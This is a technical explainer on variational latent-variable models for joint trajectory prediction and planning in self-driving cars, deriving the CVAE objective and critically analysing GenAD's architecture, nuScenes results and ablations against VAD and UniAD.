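# Variational latent models for joint trajectory prediction and planning in driving

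## Predicting, planning and the variational autoencoder

A self-driving car has to predict how the road users around it will move over the next few seconds and plan its own movement. Engineers have mostly built a separate module for each task. A newer line of work treats the two as a single generative problem. A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to model realistic movement from recorded traffic, and random samples from it provide both the forecasts for other road users and the car's own plan. Whether these samples can support a safety-critical decision depends a great deal on how the model produces them, so this section explains that process first.

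The *ego vehicle* is the self-driving car, and an *agent* is any other road user, such as a car, cyclist or pedestrian. A *trajectory* is a sequence of future positions at fixed time steps, for example every half second. Prediction takes the sensor record up to now, usually with a map, and returns trajectories for the agents; planning returns one for the ego vehicle. Both outputs are lists of coordinates, but the car decides only its own trajectory.

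*Implicit Latent Variable Model for Scene-Consistent Motion Forecasting* (Casas, Gulino et al., 2020) describes the usual pipeline, in which a detector finds the other road users, a forecasting module predicts where they will go, and a motion planner treats the forecasts as obstacles to avoid. The forecasts must cover what the agents actually go on to do, or the plan is unsafe. But covering every conceivable motion would leave the car no room to drive, so the forecasts must also be concentrated enough for it to make reasonable progress. Modules typically pass on only a compact summary of each agent (position, heading, speed, acceleration), which tends to omit uncertainty about noisy or partly hidden objects.

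Errors in early modules also carry through to later ones. This is the standard complaint against modular systems and the main argument for *end-to-end* ones, in which a single trainable network maps camera images to planned positions. According to *PRISM* (Havrylov, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), modules are easier to interpret and to develop in parallel, while training can tune every part of an end-to-end network towards the final objective, but such networks have traditionally been hard to debug. Recent end-to-end systems fall between the two, with recognisable prediction and planning stages inside one network.

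All of these systems learn mainly from recordings of people driving. The planner learns by *imitation learning*, in which training adjusts the network until its output matches what the human driver did in the same situation. A forecaster trains on the same kind of recording but learns to reproduce the other vehicles' paths. Each recorded scene has exactly one future, even when others were possible. If a driver could have gone left or right and went right, the data don't show what would have happened on the left.

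### Why a single best guess fails

Suppose an obstacle stands in the lane, and that half of all drivers pass it 2 m to the left and half 2 m to the right. A network has to output one sideways position $c$, and its training penalty is the squared distance to wherever the recorded driver went. The expected penalty is

$$\tfrac12(c+2)^2+\tfrac12(c-2)^2=c^2+4,$$

which is smallest at $c=0$. The optimal answer drives straight into the obstacle. Committing to one side, as every human in the data did, has an expected penalty of 8 m² against 4 m² for the collision. More data will not cure this, and neither will a larger network, because 0 m really is the minimum. Plain distance in place of squared distance hardly helps: every guess between −2 and +2 then scores the same 2 m on average, so hitting the obstacle costs no more than missing it.

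This problem has long been known in the literature. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2017) warned in *DESIRE* that a naively trained network with a simple loss will "average out all possible outcomes". The tutorial by Ivanovic, Leung and colleagues (2020), *Multimodal Deep Generative Models for Trajectory Prediction*, gives the example of two pedestrians walking towards each other, each free to pass on the left or the right. Averaging the two cases predicts that they collide.

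Predicting a bell curve instead of a point does not fix the problem either. In the obstacle example, the best-fitting curve is centred at 0 m with a standard deviation of about 2 m, so its most probable position is still the obstacle. The data contain two distinct kinds of future, called *modes*. A predicted distribution with several modes is *multimodal*, and the models discussed here are designed to produce such distributions.

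### A variable for what the sensors do not settle

Write $x$ for the observed scene and $y$ for the future trajectory. The device is to introduce a third quantity, a *latent variable* $z$, which nobody observes and which stands for whatever $x$ leaves open. Casas and colleagues list the sort of thing they have in mind: drivers' goals and style, how they will interact, what a traffic light is about to do. The model then builds the distribution over futures in two stages,

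$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz .$$

The factor $p(z\mid x)$ is the *conditional prior*, a network that takes the scene as input and assigns probabilities to values of $z$. The factor $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the *decoder*, which turns one value of $z$ into a trajectory or a narrow distribution over trajectories. The integral sums $p(y\mid x,z)$ over all values of $z$, weighted by $p(z\mid x)$.

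In the obstacle example, $z$ needs only two values, "left" and "right", each with a prior probability of one half. If the decoder outputs a normal distribution centred 2 m to the corresponding side, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the resulting density is about 0.66 per metre at −2 and +2, and less than a billionth at 0. The decoder can still use something very like squared error, because averaging paths within one value of $z$ is no longer dangerous.

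A two-valued $z$ is *discrete*, so the integral becomes a sum, which a computer can evaluate exactly when there are few values. Ivanovic and colleagues preferred a discrete $z$, which they found more effective than a continuous one in their own work. They advise starting with more values than seem necessary, because training drives the superfluous ones to very low probability. Their models allowed 25 values, and they report that a later analysis of one model found direct evidence in the learned weights for only 2 to 12. Each value can sometimes be read as a named manoeuvre, such as braking or turning right, but training does not guarantee this.

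A *continuous* $z$ is a vector of real numbers, usually with a Gaussian distribution. Casas and colleagues chose this form for its expressive power and made the decoder deterministic, so that all the randomness comes from $z$. Sampling is then quick because it takes only one draw of $z$ and one decoding pass. However, the integral can't be computed exactly, and the modes no longer have labels and probabilities. Estimating how likely the oncoming car is to yield therefore requires drawing many samples and sorting them.

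### Training: the evidence lower bound

Fitting the model means adjusting its networks to maximise $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of the recorded futures, over the dataset. Estimating $p(y\mid x)$ by averaging over values of $z$ drawn from the prior works poorly because most draws decode to trajectories quite unlike the recorded one and contribute almost nothing to the average.

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) solved the problem for models without an input $x$ by adding a helper network that is given the answer. *Learning Structured Output Representation using Deep Conditional Generative Models* (Sohn, Yan and Lee, 2015) extended the idea to prediction from an input and called the result the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). The helper, called the *posterior encoder* $q(z\mid x,y)$, takes the scene and the recorded future and returns a distribution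 over the values of $z$ that could have led to that future. For a driver who passed on the right, it should return "right".

The training objective follows in a few lines, which Sohn, Yan and Lee (2015) give in their *Supplementary Material*. Bayes' rule holds for every $z$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x,z)\,p(z\mid x)}{p(z\mid x,y)} .$$

Take logarithms, add and subtract $\log q(z\mid x,y)$, and average over draws of $z$ from $q$. The left side does not contain $z$, so averaging leaves it alone, and the right side sorts itself into three terms:

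$$\log p(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x,y)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_q[\log (q/p)]$ is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when the two agree and never negative. The last term compares the encoder with the true posterior, which nobody can compute, but since it cannot be negative, dropping it leaves something no larger than $\log p(y\mid x)$. What remains is the *evidence lower bound*, or ELBO:

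$$\mathrm{ELBO}=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

The first term measures how well the decoder reconstructs the recorded trajectory from the encoder's $z$. The second penalises the encoder for producing values of $z$ that are unlikely under the conditional prior, which depends only on the scene. Many texts derive the same bound more briefly using Jensen's inequality. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) takes the longer route because it shows how tight the bound is. The gap is exactly the term that dropped out, so the better the encoder matches the true posterior, the closer training comes to maximising the real likelihood.

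In the obstacle example, suppose the recorded driver went right, to +2 m. An encoder that assigns probability 1 to "right" has a reconstruction term of 0.29 and a KL penalty of $\ln 2$, or 0.69, because the prior probability of that side is one half. The bound is −0.41, which equals the true log-likelihood to two decimals. An encoder that assigned each side probability one half regardless of the recording would have no KL penalty, but half of its draws would decode to the wrong side of the obstacle, and the bound would fall to about −44.

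For Gaussian distributions the KL term has a simple formula. In one dimension, with a standard normal prior, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma^2)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,1)\big)=\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\big),$$

and for a vector $z$ with independent components the contributions add up. An encoder that returns mean 1 and variance 0.25 therefore incurs $\tfrac12(1+0.25-1+1.386)\approx 0.82$ nats, a nat being the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The measure is asymmetric. With the two distributions swapped, the value is about 2.81.

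When $z$ is continuous, training needs a gradient through $z$, but a gradient cannot pass through a random draw. Kingma and Welling's *reparameterisation trick* solves this by drawing $\varepsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and setting $z=\mu+\sigma\varepsilon$. The sample then has the right distribution and is a differentiable function of the encoder's outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A discrete $z$ with few values does not need the trick, because the program can sum over all of them.

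### What changes when the car drives

The posterior encoder needs the recorded future as input, which is unavailable on the road, so engineers discard the encoder after training. The car samples $z$ from the conditional prior and decodes it. The decoder is therefore trained on values of $z$ inferred using the recorded future, but in driving it receives values sampled without that information. Sohn and colleagues acknowledged this mismatch, noting that reconstruction is easier than prediction and that only the KL term links the training and test pipelines.

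They also tried dropping the posterior encoder and drawing $z$ from the prior during training too. The network saw one, two or three quarters of an image of a handwritten digit and had to fill in the rest. The score was the negative log-likelihood of the true completion, where lower is better. With one quarter visible, an ordinary network scored 99.75, the version without the posterior encoder 99.82, and the CVAE 68.39. With three quarters visible, the scores were much closer, at 25.99, 26.29 and 20.96 respectively. In this experiment, the latent variable helped most when more of the image was missing, and it gave no improvement without the posterior encoder. These results may not carry over to traffic. In the same paper's image segmentation task, where the score rewards a single accurate answer, the version without the encoder did best among the proposed models.

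Driving models usually put an adjustable weight $\beta$ in front of the KL term:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y\mid x,z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid x)\big).$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the ELBO. A smaller weight lets the encoder put more detail about the recorded future into $z$, which improves reconstructions, but the prior may then fail to produce the values of $z$ that the decoder was trained on. Below 1, the expression is also no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound. A larger weight pulls the encoder and prior together at the risk of posterior collapse, in which $z$ carries little or no information. Sohn and colleagues tried a larger weight as a remedy for their mismatch and found it ineffective. A common compromise is to change the weight during training. *On Improving Multimodal Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction with CVAE* (Liu and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) increases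 it linearly from zero, so that the network first learns to reconstruct and only later has to match the encoder to the prior.

Values of $\beta$ from different papers are hard to compare. The reconstruction term is a log-probability in some models and a plain distance in others, and rescaling it has the same effect as changing $\beta$.

Some models use a fixed prior, normally $\mathcal N(0,1)$ in every dimension, instead of a conditional one. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2021), in *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling*, explain that under a fixed prior the penalty applies to anything the encoder puts into $z$, including facts about the surrounding traffic that were already visible in the scene, whereas under a conditional prior it applies only to what the recorded future adds. The conditional prior is the better fit because $z$ is meant to represent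 what the scene leaves open.

### How researchers score trajectories

A few measures and tests recur throughout the field. The *L2 error* is the straight-line distance in metres between the planned position and the human driver's recorded position at the same moment. For predictions, the same quantity is called *displacement error*, given either as an average over all time steps (ADE) or at the last step alone (FDE). The *collision rate* is the share of plans in which the ego vehicle would overlap another road user. An *open-loop test* compares a plan with a recorded human drive without executing the plan. In a *closed-loop test*, the model drives in a simulator, where its actions change what happens next.

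Multimodal models need one more measure because they predict a distribution rather than a single trajectory. The *best-of-K displacement error* draws K sample trajectories and scores only the one nearest to what really happened. In the obstacle example, a model that offers −2 m and +2 m has an error of zero with K = 2, while the single guess of 0 m has an error of 2 m. The multimodal model deserves the better score here, but the measure is lenient. Absurd samples don't worsen the score as long as one sample is good, and the score doesn't reflect whether the model could identify the good one in advance. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal, who report the best of 20 samples as most pedestrian studies do, acknowledge that the protocol favours multimodal predictors.

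### The first driving models, 2017 to 2020

DESIRE, the 2017 system of Lee and colleagues, was an early use of a CVAE to forecast traffic. It draws $z$ from a fixed standard normal prior, separately for each agent, and decodes 50 candidate trajectories. A second network then scores and refines the candidates using the road layout and the other agents, which the first stage does not consider. On KITTI, a set of driving recordings from which the researchers extracted roughly 2,500 examples, the forecasts reached four seconds ahead. At that horizon, a plain network that output one trajectory was off by 3.86 m, a single random CVAE sample by 6.16 m, and the best of five such samples by 3.07 m. With ranking and refinement, the best of the top five was off by only 2.06 m, but the trajectory ranked first was off by 4.45 m. The set usually contained a good forecast, but the model could not reliably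 identify it, a weakness that many later models share. Choosing the best of five requires knowing the outcome, which a planner never does.

*Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Schmerling, Leung and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first of these models to put a CVAE inside a planner. The Stanford group studied two cars that start side by side and must swap lanes within 135 m, where either car can go first. They recorded 1,105 such encounters between pairs of human drivers in a simulator, and trained a CVAE with a discrete $z$ to predict one driver's next 1.5 seconds. The important addition was a candidate sequence of actions for the robot car, which the input $x$ contained along with the history. This let the model give different forecasts for the same scene depending on what the robot was about to do.

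The robot then planned by brute-force search over 4,096 possible action sequences. For each one, the program drew 16 human responses and averaged a penalty for near-collisions, hard acceleration and slow progress towards the target lane. It re-examined the 32 sequences with the lowest average penalties using 1,024 responses each, executed the best, and started again 0.3 seconds later. Each cycle simulated nearly 100,000 human futures on one graphics card. Against human drivers in the simulator, the robot would edge towards the lane divider, predicting that the other car would yield, and would brake if the human kept accelerating. The evidence is a set of example runs, because the researchers considered good lane-swapping close to impossible to score. They also said the robot essentially could not account for anything absent from its data, and wanted a separate emergency collision-avoidance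 system underneath it. Ivanovic and colleagues later reported a test on a full-size vehicle.

*Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach from two cars to any number of agents in view. The model treats the scene as a graph, with agents as nodes and an edge wherever one is close enough to influence another. Its $z$ takes one of 25 values, and the training objective sums over all of them exactly, with a weight $\beta$ on the KL term and an extra term that encourages $z$ to depend on the scene. The decoder outputs accelerations and steering rates instead of positions, and a simple vehicle model integrates them, so no predicted car can slide sideways. The model can optionally condition on the ego vehicle's plan. On nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, the final error for vehicles was 1.14 m after three seconds, against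 1.70 m for a baseline that assumes every car keeps its speed and heading. On five pedestrian datasets, the best-of-K final error averaged 0.41 m, less than half that of the strongest earlier model in the comparison. These were leading results in 2020 but are little guide to the current state of forecasting.

The training recipe of the early models is still in use. Liu and Olaverri-Monreal's 2026 pedestrian forecaster consists of a posterior encoder, a conditional prior and a decoder. The probabilistic part of PRISM, also from 2026, has the same components, but its $y$ is the ego vehicle's own recorded path, so the decoder outputs a plan. Of the three early systems, DESIRE and Trajectron++ use the latent variable to describe the future movements of road users and leave planning to other software, while Schmerling and colleagues' car plans by searching over hand-specified actions. Unlike these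 early systems, GenAD draws the ego vehicle's trajectory and everyone else's from one latent space.

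## One generator for the ego vehicle and the traffic

*GenAD* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses one shared variational autoencoder to generate future trajectories from camera images for every road user in view, including the ego vehicle. The paper compares this network mainly with two systems from 2023. UniAD, introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), is a single network with successive modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting the agents' motion and which patches of ground they will occupy, and planning. *VAD* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) drops the occupancy forecasts and represents roads and movements as short line segments instead of dense grids, which makes the network faster. VAD has a small version, VAD-Tiny, and a larger one, VAD-Base; GenAD takes most of its settings from VAD-Tiny.

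### The argument

UniAD and VAD forecast first and plan afterwards. The case for a single generator instead rests on four premises:

1. Prediction and planning have the same output, namely a realistic trajectory for one road user, given the map and everyone else.
2. Realistic trajectories share a common structure. Most are straight lines at constant speed, some are curves of nearly constant curvature, and very few zigzag.
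3. The ego vehicle and the agents influence each other. If the ego vehicle changes lane, the car behind may react, and its reaction changes what the ego vehicle should do next. A forecast that comes before the plan leaves this out.
4. The future is uncertain, so a model should produce a distribution over trajectories and not a single one.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that one model should learn what realistic trajectories look like and generate everybody's at the same time.

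The outputs have the same format, although the car chooses its own trajectory and can only estimate the others. They also share some structure, but only to a limited extent. In Hu and colleagues' forecasting tests, assuming that every agent keeps its current velocity gave an average error of 2.13 m, against 0.71 m for the best of UniAD's several forecasts. Scoring only the best forecast favors UniAD, but the constant-velocity assumption evidently misses a good deal of how agents move.

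The criticism that planners neglect the mutual influence between the ego vehicle and the traffic is fair for VAD but too strong for UniAD. In VAD, the ego vehicle's vector collects information from the agents' vectors but passes none back, so the forecast for the car behind cannot depend on the ego vehicle's intentions. UniAD's forecasting module already includes an ego vector among the agents' vectors and predicts all their movements jointly. Adding that vector reduced the average forecasting error only from 0.755 m to 0.747 m, so the ego vehicle's influence on the traffic was slight by this measure.

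A model can also account for mutual influence without generating everything at once. Schmerling and colleagues' 2017 planner fed the robot car's candidate actions into the forecaster, and *PPAD* (2023) alternates repeatedly between prediction and planning. The premises support letting the ego vehicle and the agents exchange information and share a decoder. Only the fourth premise gives a reason to use a random latent variable. The experiments make it possible to roughly separate the effects of these design choices.

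### From camera images to one vector per road user

GenAD takes two seconds of video, or five frames, from six cameras around the car. A standard image network, ResNet-50, extracts visual features from each image. GenAD then maps these features to a *bird's-eye view*, a 100 × 100 grid of vectors covering the ground around the car. It aligns the grids from earlier frames with the car's present position to correct for the car's own movement.

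The transfer relies on *attention*, an operation that lets one set of vectors collect information from another. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V .$$

The rows of $Q$ belong to the vectors that receive information, and those of $K$ and $V$ to the vectors that supply it. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how relevant each supplier is to each receiver, and a scaling based on the vector length $d$ keeps the scores in a convenient range. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, which are used to average the suppliers' values for each receiver. *Cross-attention* passes information between two different sets of vectors, and *self-attention* passes it among the members of one set. Deformable attention reduces computation by restricting each receiver to a few locations that the network selects.

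GenAD builds two sets of *tokens* from the grid. Each token is a vector of 256 numbers that stands for one thing in the scene. The 100 map tokens decode into lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings, each drawn as 20 points. The 300 agent tokens decode into the position, orientation and category of other road users. Most scenes have far fewer than 300 agents, so the remaining agent tokens are spare.

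GenAD then adds one token for the ego vehicle and applies self-attention to all 301. Writing $I$ for this combined set and $M$ for the map tokens, the two updates are

$$I\leftarrow \mathrm{SA}(I,I,I),\qquad I\leftarrow \mathrm{CA}(I,M,M),$$

where SA is a self-attention block and CA a cross-attention block, both with three layers. After the first update, the ego token contains information about the traffic and every agent token contains information about the ego vehicle. The second adds the road layout.

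This exchange happens before any trajectory is generated, so the token for the car behind can reflect where the ego vehicle is and what it seems likely to do, but not the trajectory that the program later samples for the ego vehicle. The program then samples $z$ separately for each road user, and no later step makes the samples consistent with each other.

### A latent space for trajectories

GenAD has two networks that each output a Gaussian distribution over $z$ with 512 independent components. The trajectory encoder takes a recorded future trajectory and returns a mean $\mu_f$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_f$ for each component. The instance encoder takes a road user's token and returns $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$. In the terms of the previous section, the trajectory encoder is the posterior encoder and the instance encoder is the conditional prior. The paper's term "trajectory prior" can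 mislead, because it refers to what the model learns from the recorded futures.

With annotations every half second and a horizon of three seconds, a trajectory consists of six positions, or twelve numbers. The latent vector has more than forty times as many, so it is not a compressed code in the usual sense, and its size does not force the network to learn what trajectories have in common. Only the random noise in $z$, the KL penalty and the decoder can push the network to learn this.

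The decoder works one step at a time. A *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, is a small network that repeatedly updates a state vector, with learned gates that determine how much of the old state to keep. GenAD uses the sampled $z$ as the initial state. At each step the GRU, written $g$, computes the next state, and a second small network $d_w$ converts that state into a position, or *waypoint*:

$$z_{t+1}=g(z_t),\qquad w_{t+1}=d_w(z_{t+1}).$$

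In a toy version, $z$ would hold only a position and a speed, $g$ would move the position forward by half a second of travel, and $d_w$ would return the position. Starting from zero, a draw with a speed of 10 m/s would give waypoints at 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m. A draw with 11 m/s would stretch the whole sequence, ending at 33 m. GenAD's network has to learn its own update rule, but a single draw also fixes its entire trajectory.

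The paper introduces this decoder by factoring the probability of a trajectory into a product in which each waypoint depends on $z$ and the waypoints before it. Since $g$ and $d_w$ are deterministic and the waypoints do not feed back into $g$, all the randomness comes from the initial draw of $z$. The model can represent a driver who is uncertain now about whether to yield, but it does not draw a separate sample for a later event, such as a pedestrian deciding two seconds from now to step out. The initial $z$ has to encode all such events.

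### The losses

The training loss has four parts,

$$J=J_{\text{prior}}+\lambda_{\text{plan}}J_{\text{plan}}+\lambda_{\text{map}}J_{\text{map}}+\lambda_{\text{det}}J_{\text{det}},$$

and Zheng and colleagues set all the weights to 1. The last two parts compare the decoded map and the detected road users with human annotations, which keeps the tokens tied to real objects.

$J_{\text{prior}}$ covers the reconstruction of the recorded trajectories:

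$$J_{\text{prior}}=L_{\text{tra}}(\hat T_e,T_e)+\frac{1}{N_a}L_{\text{tra}}(\hat T_a,T_a)+\lambda_c L_{\text{focal}}(\hat C_a,C_a).$$

Here $T_e$ is the ego vehicle's recorded trajectory, $T_a$ contains the recorded trajectories of the $N_a$ agents, and hats mark the model's outputs. The last term penalises wrong agent categories, such as classifying a cyclist as a pedestrian. It uses the focal loss, which gives more weight to cases that the network classifies poorly.

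The trajectory loss $L_{\text{tra}}$ contains the absolute difference between the decoded and the recorded positions, plus three constraints from VAD. Two of them penalise a distance $d$ that falls below a threshold $\delta$:

$$\ell=\max(0,\ \delta-d).$$

Jiang and colleagues set the threshold for nearby agents at 1.5 m sideways and 3 m lengthways, and for the road boundary at 1 m. A plan that passes another car 1 m to the side gets a penalty of 0.5 for that time step, and one that leaves 2 m gets none. The third constraint penalises the angle between the ego vehicle's movement and the nearest lane line. All three constraints are hand-written driving rules that the researchers added to the imitation objective, and none is part of the ELBO.

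$J_{\text{plan}}$ is the KL divergence between the two distributions over $z$. For independent Gaussian components it is

$$J_{\text{plan}}=\sum_{j=1}^{512}\left[\ln\frac{\sigma_{f,j}}{\sigma_{i,j}}+\frac{\sigma_{i,j}^2+(\mu_{i,j}-\mu_{f,j})^2}{2\sigma_{f,j}^2}-\frac12\right].$$

If the standard deviations agree and the means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation in each of the 512 components, the sum is 2.56 nats. If the means differ by half a standard deviation, it is 64 nats. The formula puts the scene-based distribution first, as the paper does. This reverses the order in the ELBO, and the order affects how varied the samples can be.

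According to the paper, $J_{\text{prior}}$ trains the trajectory encoder, the GRU and the decoders, using trajectories reconstructed from the recorded future. Only $J_{\text{plan}}$ then trains the instance encoder to predict where a road user is likely to go. On this description, the collision rule applies to reconstructions of human driving, which seldom includes collisions. The rule would then affect the plans the car makes from its cameras only indirectly, by shaping the latent space.

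The trajectory encoder and the losses are used only in training. On the road, the car computes the tokens, samples $z$ for each road user from the instance encoder's Gaussian, and runs the GRU and the waypoint decoder. The paper specifies a random draw rather than the Gaussian's mean. Its tables give one score per setting, with no spread over repeated draws, so we can't tell from them how much the plan would vary from one draw to another.

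### A decoder that sees only z

The decoder of a CVAE receives both the scene $x$ and the latent variable. GenAD's equations leave the scene out of the decoder:

$$p(y\mid x)=\int p(y\mid z)\,p(z\mid x)\,dz .$$

The trajectory encoder does not receive the scene either. Camera images, the map and traffic affect a trajectory only by shifting and stretching the distribution from which $z$ is sampled.

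*Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) describes a model that also decodes with a GRU but still uses the more usual arrangement, in which the GRU receives both the sampled $z$ and an encoding of the observed scene. The model also outputs a Gaussian distribution for each next position, so some randomness remains after $z$ is sampled.

GenAD's decoder has no source of information other than the latent variable $z$, so $z$ has to encode the whole trajectory and not just what the sensors leave uncertain. For example, if a car is on a left-hand bend and its driver may or may not brake, the decoder in a CVAE can get the bend from the scene, and $z$ needs to encode only the braking. In GenAD, $z$ has to encode both.

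One benefit is that the decoder cannot learn to ignore $z$. A CVAE's decoder sometimes does, because the scene already explains most of the trajectory. If GenAD's decoder ignored $z$, it would produce the same path for every road user in every scene, and the reconstruction loss would be very high. The sampled futures may still lack variety, because the Gaussian for a given scene may be so narrow that all its draws decode to nearly the same trajectory.

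The disadvantage is that the decoder has no map. If a draw of $z$ encodes a path half a metre too far to the right, the decoder produces that path even where there is a kerb. A decoder with access to the scene could in principle learn to keep every draw on the road. In GenAD the instance encoder alone has to prevent such paths, by placing its Gaussian where nearly every likely value of $z$ decodes to an acceptable trajectory.

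*ORION* (2025) combines a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, with a planner that outputs coordinates. It maps a single planning token and the recorded ego trajectory to Gaussians in a shared latent space, then reuses GenAD's GRU decoder to produce a plan. According to the paper, its autoencoder serves a different function from GenAD's because it connects the language model's reasoning to an action and takes only the ego vehicle's perspective.

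### Results on nuScenes

Zheng and colleagues trained GenAD on 700 of the 1,000 scenes in nuScenes, with 60 passes through the data on eight consumer graphics cards. They reported open-loop results on the 150 validation scenes. The table gives their figures for the most relevant vision-based systems. "Average" is the mean of the values at one, two and three seconds.

| Measure | VAD-Tiny | VAD-Base | UniAD | GenAD |
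|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average L2 error (m) | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| L2 error at 1 s (m) | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| L2 error at 2 s (m) | 1.23 | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| L2 error at 3 s (m) | 2.06 | 1.98 | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| Average collision rate (%) | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| Collision rate at 1 s (%) | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Collision rate at 2 s (%) | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
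| Collision rate at 3 s (%) | 1.33 | 1.17 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Frames per second | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 6.7 |

GenAD's plans were 30% closer to the human drive than VAD-Tiny's and 12% closer than UniAD's. Its collision rate was 40% below VAD-Tiny's but well above UniAD's. The speeds of GenAD and the two VAD models were measured on the same machine, but UniAD's was measured on different hardware, so speed comparisons with UniAD are approximate.

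Researchers average these errors in two ways. The table uses the errors at exactly one, two and three seconds. Jiang and colleagues averaged VAD's errors over all the time steps up to each of those moments, which includes the easy early ones and gives much lower figures of 0.78 m for VAD-Tiny and 0.72 m for VAD-Base. They compared the 0.72 m with UniAD's 1.03 m and reported a 30% improvement, but VAD-Base has a larger error than UniAD when both are measured the same way. GenAD scores 0.52 m and 0.19% when averaged over all the time steps.

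Even under the stricter rule, reported results for VAD-Base differ. *PPAD* re-evaluated it and reports an L2 error of 1.07 m and a collision rate of 0.42%, both better than the 1.22 m and 0.53% in GenAD's table. If *PPAD*'s figures are right, GenAD's lead over VAD-Base in L2 error shrinks from 0.31 m to 0.16 m, and its advantage in collision rate disappears.

The differences in collision rate also come from few collisions. The validation set has 150 scenes of 20 seconds with two annotated frames per second, which gives about 6,000 starting points for a plan. A difference of a tenth of a percentage point is about six plans, and neighbouring frames of one scene are not independent.

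Zheng and colleagues attribute UniAD's lower collision rate to its additional training labels for tracking and occupancy, which are laborious to produce. Hu and colleagues' experiments make this explanation plausible. Adding the occupancy module to an otherwise complete UniAD cut the collision rate from 0.717% to 0.430%, while the L2 error fell only from 1.014 m to 1.004 m.

UniAD also corrects its plan while driving. An optimiser shifts the network's proposed trajectory away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In a separate test of the planner, this step lowered the collision rate at three seconds from 1.39% to 1.05% and raised the L2 error from 1.76 m to 1.81 m. Hu and colleagues accepted worse imitation for the sake of safety. GenAD, as its paper describes it, has no such step and uses the decoder's trajectory directly as the plan.

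GenAD also forecast the motion of other road users better than VAD-Tiny, though this gain was smaller than the gain in planning. On a score that accounts for false detections, it reached 0.59 for cars and 0.34 for pedestrians, against 0.56 and 0.29 for VAD-Tiny. Object detection rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.29, and the precision of the predicted map rose from 0.44 to 0.56 at the middle of three tolerance levels. Part of the planning gain may therefore come from a more accurate map of the road. All these figures are open-loop results from early 2024. Zheng and colleagues later reported a success rate in simulation of about 16% for GenAD, against 15% for their rerun of VAD.

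### How much the latent space contributes

An *ablation* removes or adds one component and measures what changes. *GenAD* ablates the self-attention between the ego vehicle and the agents, the latent trajectory space, and the GRU that steps through that space. Without the latent space, the GRU starts directly from the scene tokens. Without the GRU, the network decodes the whole trajectory from $z$ at once.

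| Configuration | Average L2 (m) | Average collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VAD-Tiny | 1.30 | 0.72 |
| VAD-Tiny with ego-agent attention | 1.10 | 0.63 |
| GenAD without latent space or GRU | 1.11 | 0.70 |
| GenAD with latent space only | 1.02 | 0.60 |
| GenAD with GRU only | 1.02 | 0.56 |
| Complete GenAD | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| GenAD without ego-agent attention | 1.02 | 1.22 |

VAD-Tiny with the new attention step and GenAD without its generative modules have almost the same L2 error, 1.10 m and 1.11 m, so the improvement can be roughly divided among the components. The complete GenAD improves on VAD-Tiny by 0.39 m, of which 0.19 m is achieved without the latent space or the GRU. Adding the latent space reduces the error by 0.09 m without the GRU and by 0.11 m with it. The latent space therefore accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the GRU for about another quarter.

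The balance is different for collisions. The latent space contributes 0.10 to 0.13 percentage points of the total reduction of 0.29, and the GRU contributes 0.14 to 0.17, which leaves almost nothing for the rest of the architecture. But adding the attention step to VAD-Tiny reduced collisions by 0.09 points, so this split is less certain than the one for L2 error.

The gains from the two modules mostly just add up, although Zheng and colleagues stress that the modules work especially well together. Each module alone reduces the error by 0.09 m, and the two together reduce it by 0.20 m, which is 0.02 m more than the sum. Without repeated training runs, that extra 0.02 m could be chance. The collision rate at one second gives an idea of the noise. It is 0.06% with neither module, 0.23% with the latent space alone, 0.18% with the GRU alone and 0.06% with both. These rates correspond to between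 about 4 and 14 colliding plans.

Masking the attention between the ego vehicle and the agents has the largest effect, nearly tripling the collision rate from 0.43% to 1.22%. At one second, the rate rises from 0.06% to 0.70%. Zheng and colleagues infer that the model cannot learn the true distribution of trajectories without these interactions. A simpler explanation is that the car was planning with little information about traffic, because the mask may have closed the ego token's direct route to that information, which is self-attention. Zheng and colleagues do not specify whether the mask blocked one direction or both, or whether they retrained the network with the mask in place. Testing the claim about mutual influence would require a mask that stopped the agents' tokens from receiving information about the ego vehicle but left the other direction open.

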